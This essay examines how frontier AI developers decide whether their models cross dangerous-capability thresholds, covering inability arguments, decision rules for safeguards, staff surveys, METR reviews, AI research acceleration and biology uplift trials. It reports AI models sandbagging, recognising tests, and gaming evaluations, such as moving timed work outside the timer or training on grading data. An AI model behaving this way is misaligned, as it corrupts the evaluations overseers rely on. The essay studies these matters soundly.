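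If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each one, and decides how to measure whether they work. At the High level, the safeguards must be ready before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and its 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified them. Anthropic's safeguards for known weapons include real-time filters, vetted access for people who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. For new weapons, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of request.

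A belief about a model's limits can keep this process from starting. OpenAI applies the framework only to releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't already address. Someone has to judge what is plausible before there are any results.

### Inability as a written argument

When a model falls short of every threshold, the company makes an inability argument for releasing it, which is that the model is safe because it isn't capable of causing severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. It still listed "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer might make to show that a model would not cause severe harm on its own initiative. The list appears under the heading of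 safeguards, although the company did not build this limitation and the next model may not share it.

Anthropic expects a similar progression. When it first becomes plausible that an AI system could sabotage the work of people who rely on it, Anthropic thinks a developer's case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would need to add evidence about monitoring, restrictions on what the system can access, and whether it tends to deceive people.

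Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of this later stage. Its argument about sabotage has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act without anyone noticing. Other claims concern how likely the models are to have harmful tendencies and whether Anthropic's protections would stop them. Anthropic lists two limitations of the argument: the models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and this ability might change suddenly with scale. The next model, Mythos 5.1, was somewhat better at acting covertly than earlier ones, but Anthropic concluded that this did not raise the overall risk. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the argument depended only on the models being unable to act covertly.

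An inability argument can stop holding, most obviously when a new model scores higher. Better tools may also let the same model do more. OpenAI also requires a new assessment when a change in how people can use a model means the old one no longer applies, for example when the company publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further. The argument also fails if the model "sandbags", meaning that it performs worse in tests than in real use. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a way round the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

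### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

After all this testing, a developer may still be unsure whether its model has the ability. A simple rule from decision theory shows how that uncertainty should affect the choice. The developer should build a safeguard if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the chance, as the developer sees it, that the model has the dangerous ability, and *r* is the share of the harm that the safeguard would prevent. *L* is the loss to expect if the model has the ability and nobody builds the safeguard, and *C* is the safeguard's cost, including lost customers and delays. Dividing both sides by r × L gives a cut-off: build if *p* is greater than C / (r × L).

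To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a filter costs $10 million and would prevent 80% of the $500 million loss expected if the model has the ability. The filter is worth building if the chance of that is above 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. A developer who puts the chance at 2% wouldn't build it, while one who puts it at 30% would, even if they had the same model, budget and concern for the public.

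The cut-off is higher if the developer would not bear the whole loss. Most victims of an attack would be strangers, and the developer might pay only a tenth of the damage through lawsuits and lost business. Its own *L* would then be $50 million, and the cut-off would be 0.25.

| Believed chance (p) | Share of the loss borne | Expected saving | Builds a $10 million filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | All | $8 million | No |
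| 0.3 | All | $120 million | Yes |
| 0.2 | One-tenth | $8 million | No |
| 0.3 | One-tenth | $12 million | Yes |

Neither the first nor the third developer built the filter, although one thinks the danger is ten times as likely as the other does. An outsider who sees only this decision cannot tell whether a developer sincerely believes in the limit or is indifferent to other people's losses. The best evidence of a company's beliefs would come from a case where the outsider also knew roughly what the company stood to lose.

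By the same arithmetic, a developer's beliefs affect which tests it runs. With a perfect test, the developer who puts the chance at 2% and would bear the whole loss could build the filter only if the model needed it, so the test would be worth 0.02 × (400 − 10), or $7.8 million. If the same developer put the chance at 0.1%, the test would be worth only $390,000, and an expensive study with human volunteers might look like a waste of money. A developer who is wrongly confident that its model is harmless therefore has little reason to pay for a test that would reveal the mistake.

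### Shown, or not ruled out

Developers rarely put a number on *p* and instead tend to use one of two standards of proof. Under the first, a developer applies the safeguard only if someone has shown that the model has the ability. Under the second, it applies the safeguard unless someone has ruled the ability out. The two standards lead to different decisions only when testers cannot tell whether the model has the ability, in which case only the second requires the safeguard.

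With the figures above, waiting for proof would be a bad mistake, since the filter is worth building if there is more than a 2.5% chance that the model has the ability. But the second standard is not always better. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the cut-off would be 50%, and failing to rule out the ability would not be enough to justify the safeguard. Developers can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before halting development than before adding a filter.

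The frameworks mix the two standards. Anthropic moved towards the second in October 2024, when it began requiring a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. OpenAI's procedure is closer to the first. If a model's scores on the automated tests stay below the levels set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further steps. But OpenAI also promises to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

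Companies sometimes act before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the existing thresholds give little guidance for such decisions. It proposes adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has begun to remove.

### Why a tax on harm does not correct a mistaken belief

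If developers skip safeguards because other people would bear most of the loss, a government could charge them an amount equal to the harm they do to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. In the example, the tax would lower the cut-off from 0.25 back to 0.025. But it would not change *p*, so a developer who put the chance at 2% would still skip the filter, even if the regulator put it at 30%.

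Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem using an economic model with one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI system to everyone or try it on a limited group to learn how harmful it is. In the second, the developer can release the system fully or withdraw it. The harm falls on everyone, including people who never use the system.

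Suppose that each user gains *u* from the system but expects to suffer harm *h* from using it. Each additional user also harms every other person a little. Society's estimate of that harm per person is *s*, and the developer's is *d*, which is lower because the developer is more optimistic. With *N* households and one developer, the second-period release benefits society only if

u − h ≥ (N + 1) × s

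An unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases whenever u − h ≥ d. A tax on the harm that actually occurs makes the developer count the harm to everyone else too, but the developer still relies on its own estimate, *d*, so the condition becomes u − h ≥ (N + 1) × d. The tax works perfectly if *d* equals *s*. If *d* is lower, the developer still releases too readily, and a developer who is certain that its system is harmless expects to pay no tax.

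The government could instead charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate. The right tax would have to include a correction for the gap between *s* and *d*, so more optimistic developers would pay more. But only the developer knows *d*, and it would save money by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax that takes all the revenue can still stop a release the regulator already knows to be harmful. But a simple tax rate generally cannot make each developer run a trial of the right size in the first period, because each developer's response depends on its private beliefs.

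They propose that the regulator control the trial directly. It either permits a full release or limits how many people can use the system, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. This works whatever the developer believes. Financial regulators already do something similar when they let companies test new products on small groups of customers.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing the system in the second period ends the harm, which would not be true if anyone could download its weights. They also measure success by society's estimate of the harm. If the regulator shared the developer's mistaken belief that a system was harmless, mandatory approval would not help.

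### What the law leaves to the developer

Neither of the main laws that now apply to these frameworks sets up an approval system of this kind. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is a much lower bar than OpenAI sets for severe harm. Anthropic (2026) has recommended a definition in line with SB 53's for further legislation. But SB 53 sets no capability thresholds, so each developer chooses its own, along with the tests and safeguards.

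The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further by requiring signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This limits a developer's freedom to leave a threat off the list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own criteria in 2025, but the separate document it published in May 2026 to address its duties under both laws covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer still sets its own risk levels and decides what risk is acceptable, but it must justify these choices and allow a margin for error.

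SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a legal reason not to understate what their models can do. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely and reasonably believed its model could not help anyone build a weapon does not violate the ban by saying so, even if it was wrong.

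## Testing for a limit, and staff judgement when the tests run out

Developers choose their own tests, so a team's expectations of a model can affect what the team finds. A team that expects failure has good reason to start with an easy rule-out test, which takes few resources to run. But an easy test is useful only while models fail it, and a team that expected years of failures may have nothing harder ready when a model passes.

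Low expectations also make elicitation look like wasted effort, and poor elicitation makes failure more likely. Suppose a team puts the chance that its model has a dangerous ability at *p*. Let *m* be the chance that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway, because the testers didn't draw it out, and assume that a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

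p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If *p* is 20%, a failure under careful testing, where *m* is 5%, lowers the chance to about 1.2%. With careless testing, where *m* is 50%, the chance falls only to 11%. The $10 million filter in the earlier example was worth building if the chance was above 2.5%, so only the careful test would justify leaving it out. But a team that started at 2% would be at about 1% after even a careless test, and would see no reason to run a better one.

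Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several attempts. Both techniques were well known by then. Separately, Anthropic had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold margin in its rules.

Better elicitation can matter as much as a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a task in which the model makes a small program for AI chips run faster. The card equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. A tester using only the standard scaffold could have reported that Opus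 4.6 fell short of a day's expert work on this task, although the same model exceeded a week's with the experimental scaffold.

Mistakes in the test software can also hide an ability. Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text, even those that could handle a million. It re-ran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its conclusions. Testers who expect a low score can easily miss a bug like this, because the result looks right.

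### Models that underperform or recognise a test

Even careful testers can get a misleading result if a model deliberately underperforms. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, checked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It had another AI review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out during the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded, partly from this review, that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in the results.

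This method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that oversights in its evaluations had put it at risk of overestimating how reliable such monitoring was. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness, and behave differently than in ordinary use. Because a model may not mention this awareness in its reasoning, Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of it in Mythos Preview's internal activity and tried suppressing them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

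Models can also score too high by cheating. The review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases, and Anthropic saw two new tricks from Mythos Preview. In one task, the model moved the slow part of a computation outside the timed section. In another, it found the grading data and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic discarded these trials and had people check the top scores.

### Experts who expected more time

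Outside experts have underestimated models too. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. It asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

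Most of the experts thought that models would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team in April 2025, before the study came out.

The test covers practical knowledge about virology, and a high score doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a virus. The experts might fairly answer that they were wrong only about the test, and that the danger was still as far off as they had thought. But they had made their own risk estimate depend on that test, so by their own reasoning they should have concluded in 2025 that the annual risk was already five times their baseline. They also thought that mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models could together bring it back down to about 0.4%. Someone who expected the ability after 2030 would have seen little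 urgency in adopting either measure.

### Research tasks that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic's attempts to show that its models can't automate AI research illustrate how a developer's evidence changes as its tests saturate. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds it up further. Until February 2026, its threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. It tested models on research tasks that it considered likely prerequisites, so a model that failed them was probably not close to the threshold.

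The table shows three of these tasks, with the score Anthropic treated as equal to 40 hours of expert work. The first is the chip program described above, with the standard scaffold for Opus 4.6.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 40-hour mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program for AI chips run faster | 252-fold | 190-fold | 399-fold | 300-fold |
| Forecasting a data series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 |
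| Writing a compiler, which translates code for a computer (hard tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% |

Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave any evidence that its models couldn't automate AI research, although Mythos Preview scored below the threshold on the compiler task. That failure would have ruled out the ability if passing the task were necessary for it, but Anthropic didn't make that argument and used none of these scores in its decision. It also stopped reporting several tasks with capped scores, because recent models did too well on them to be told apart.

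METR's own tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it put this at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That interval runs from about a day's work to more than a week's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

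### Sixteen colleagues on Opus 4.6

With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey when it decided in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its risk report that month, Anthropic said none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

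METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording also leaned towards ruling the ability out. Staff were told in the opening line that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision, and the crucial question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic then went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if anyone had ticked "unlikely" after misreading the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but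 found no sign in them of strong pressure on the five to change their minds.

One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

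METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic's report established this. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It relied instead on its own tests and on the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

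Much of that reassurance came only after the release, and a developer can't rely on months of uneventful public use when deciding whether to release a model. METR's review of a separate report on Opus 4.6 and sabotage had the same weakness, since METR said it would have been less confident without the preceding weeks of public use.

METR's agreement still carries some weight. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review on automated research, but METR published its criticisms without redactions.

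The survey mattered less because Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard its rules would require of a model over the threshold. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 explains that the aim was to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability to comply with the rules. Anthropic was admitting that it might be wrong about the limit, and doing some of the work it would have had to do if it had judged the model to be over the threshold.

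### One officer's judgement on Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6. This time it left the answers alone, which was the better procedure even though the result was less comfortable.

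Anthropic based the decision mainly on a judgement, rather than on the survey. It said that it had used the model heavily in its daily work and that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called the judgement informed but admitted that its basis was hard to show to outsiders, because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test.

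Anthropic gave three examples of failures. In one, the model wrote a long technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another, a user asked whether Anthropic's software would accept a certain kind of message. The model confidently gave two contradictory explanations before the user told it to run a test. The test took one request and showed that the second explanation was wrong. In the third, the model re-ran identical code in many of about 160 extra experiments to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

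A manager would worry about a junior researcher who did these things, but Anthropic picked the examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often such failures happen or how much useful work the model did in between. An outside group found the model more capable when it gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. They also noticed overconfidence and poor judgement about which ideas were good, and warned that the test problem was unusually easy to check.

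An officer who sees hundreds of researchers using a model learns things that no benchmark covers, such as whether anyone trusts it with a vague, week-long project. Staff named such projects as one of the model's weaknesses. But the officer works for the company whose model is under review, and nobody outside can repeat the observation, so readers have to take it on trust more than they would a low score on a published task.

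### A different threshold

By the time of the Mythos Preview decision, Anthropic had replaced the threshold. Under the rules it adopted in February 2026 and adjusted in April, a model crosses the new threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. A model that could do only an entry-level researcher's job no longer qualifies.

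Anthropic had attached two dangers to the old threshold and now treats them separately. It made the requirement much more demanding only for the feedback loop, so the change was more complicated than a developer raising the bar as its model approaches. The other danger is that a widely used model with access to important systems might sabotage them. Anthropic said that its new threshold for this danger was similar in spirit to the old one and that several of its past models would meet it, and it wrote a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview.

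Anthropic's reason was that a feedback loop depends on how much AI itself speeds up progress. A company may also progress faster because it hires more people or buys more chips, and those gains should not count toward the threshold. Doubling each person's output also doesn't double the pace of research, because the easiest improvements come first and researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic wanted to use the threshold to identify the loop early, before progress became extremely fast.

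The second way of crossing the threshold also addresses one of METR's criticisms. METR had pointed out that AI might run every experiment and analyse every result while people only chose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even though the AI had not replaced everyone.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic combined the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks into a single measure of ability, adapted from an index by Epoch AI. It then compared how fast its own best models had improved on this measure before and after a chosen date. A steady rate would have ruled out the danger that AI was speeding up progress. But with Mythos Preview, progress became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on the date chosen, so this test, too, could no longer rule that out.

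Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the change:

- The people responsible for the main advances told the company that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic thought this its most direct evidence but kept the details secret, apart from telling some outside reviewers more.
- Earlier models would have caused any acceleration that went into building Mythos Preview, so the bend said nothing about Mythos Preview's own effect.
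- Staff reported large gains in productivity, but these do not translate directly into faster progress.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them, although the company had checked only the positive claims.

The second reason is the weakest. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, a more capable one should be expected to cause an even larger one. The third reason depends on what staff meant when they said AI made them more productive.

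### How well people judge their own speed

METR had tested this kind of self-report in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

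Those tools are long out of date, and METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. Many developers refused to take part or held back some of their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thought this probably made the gain look smaller than it was. The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the developers' mistake about it is still relevant, because they were wrong by almost 40 percentage points about work they had just finished.

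In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated their own gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average, though the estimates varied widely. An earlier Claude system card had reported a median gain of twofold among heavy users. A forum user called wunan doubted even the twofold figure, citing METR's trial.

Redwood Research argued that nobody could interpret the fourfold figure without knowing the question. Its preferred definition is how much faster the whole staff would have to work, in everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. Another definition is how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand, which can give a much larger number. If an employee used AI to make a set of charts that she would never have bothered to make herself, last week's work would have taken far longer without AI, even though the company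 gained only the charts.

Redwood then estimated what a true fourfold gain, by its preferred definition, would do to AI progress. It assumed that progress on algorithms grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. With four times the labour and the same computing power, that gives

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

Redwood attributed about two-thirds of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster employees don't affect. The overall pace would therefore be

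(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast as before, not far from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. By the same formula, a doubling would take a gain of about 5.3-fold. Anthropic had estimated that it would take a gain roughly ten times larger than staff had reported, or about 40-fold, and hadn't published the model behind that figure.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Redwood thought a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 was somewhat plausible. The same fourfold gain would then make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, so whether progress would reach the threshold depends on one exponent, which nobody has measured well. Other analysts stress bottlenecks. In a discussion of an estimate by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader considered a case in which a researcher spends half their time on necessary work other than coding. Even instant coding could then at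 most double the researcher's output.

Redwood's best guess was that the true gain was about 1.55-fold rather than fourfold, which by its own formula would speed up progress by less than a fifth. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people spent on it, and question employees who had thought carefully about what the different definitions mean.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

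Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next few models. In June 2026, it judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. In July, it said Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 and crossed neither part of the threshold. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 "well below" the company's researchers. The comparison with staff matters mostly for the first part of the threshold, because a model can speed up research a great deal without being as good as a researcher.

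Evidence about speed was changing faster. In the August 2026 risk report, which included an updated version of the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged signs of acceleration. It also had an internal model that appeared stronger than any it had released, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public version of the report with what METR had disclosed about the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

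Outsiders can seldom compare a company's public statements with its private writing. Here the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

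METR had seen the private version because Anthropic let it investigate inside the company for 11 weeks, ending in late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Using Anthropic's combined benchmark measure, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

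There are reasons for caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR (2026) reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

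The threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. On these figures, Anthropic could reasonably say it had not clearly reached a doubling, but could not rule one out.

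METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop). From her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's rules, "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have already happened.

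METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who had good reasons to distrust the fourfold survey figure had apparently underestimated the overall effect. They also had worse data. Including Anthropic's unreleased models refutes the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace, but someone who looked only at the company's public models could still make it.

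Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, four days after METR's findings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In its system card, the latest for a Claude model, Anthropic again judged that the model had not triggered the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's verdict on new biological weapons but rejected the one on automated research as inconsistent with METR's estimate. He described such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then somebody decides. Even on biology, he wanted to know what score would have changed the verdict.

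Zinner reports that Anthropic decided in the same month that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. This need not contradict the system card, since a company can think that its current model falls short of the threshold and still expect the next one to meet it. If tests lag behind the models, it is sensible to decide based on a forecast, and doing so meant that Anthropic no longer had to prove the ability before acting on it.

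Changing the verdict may have had only modest immediate consequences for Anthropic. In February, the company had said that if it became less confident that its models fell short of the threshold, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. If that was the main consequence, Anthropic had less to gain from concluding that its models fell short than it would have if crossing the threshold had meant halting development.

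## Safeguards adopted before an ability is proved, and the cost of overestimating

When Anthropic's tests of research ability stopped being informative, the company relied on its own judgement that its models fell short. In biology, the same problem led it to add safeguards. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026, when it introduced version three of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results alone weren't enough to make a strong case that it was high.

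### A trial that newer models overtook

Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models came out before the trial ended. Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) probably describes it.

In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked without human help on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without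 it (6.6%).

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only nine people finished and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

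On-screen tests gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without it. In the laboratory, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

One of the people who ran the laboratory trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that its result surprised most biology experts and superforecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. Experts had underestimated how soon models would score highly on virology questions, but they overestimated how much models would help with hands-on laboratory work. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

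A developer that waits for this kind of proof will usually get it for a model it has already replaced. The post recommends running such trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent, since recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It makes an exception to this schedule for releases a company can't reverse, because a later trial would be too late to help.

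A developer in the zone of ambiguity knows little about *p*, the chance that its model has the ability. Its decision under the rule p × r × L > C therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguard works and what it costs.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI took an early precaution of this kind in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, and its main evidence was how fluently the model wrote. It published only a much smaller version at first, then released larger ones in stages. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

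For nine months, most outside researchers could not study the largest version of GPT-2. The delay also gave less protection than OpenAI might have hoped, because two researchers at Brown University announced in August that they had trained a copy. Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. GPT-2 now looks too weak to have done much of what OpenAI feared, but later models made convincing machine-written text commonplace, so OpenAI's concern was arguably premature rather than wrong.

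### Two biology decisions in 2025

By May 2025, Anthropic's rules required it to either rule out a dangerous ability or apply stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outscored the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on important tests, and Anthropic wrote that it therefore "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Anthropic later said it was worried that the model could help people with basic science backgrounds who were trying to develop weapons.

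Anthropic presented the decision as proactive, although its rules left it little choice if it couldn't rule the ability out.

Besides filters and rewards for finding jailbreaks, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One capped how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that cap, which would give the company time to notice.

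Anthropic expected the filters to need only moderate extra computing power. It acknowledged that they might occasionally block legitimate questions, but didn't say how often. To limit this, it designed them to block extended help with weapons rather than single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nearly a year later, with the question still unsettled, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview protections that were at least as strong.

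OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the product as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included a two-stage monitor like the one Anthropic had planned, in which a fast filter passed conversations about biology to a slower reasoning model. Legitimate biologists' conversations will reach the second stage far more often than other people's.

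### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of "High"

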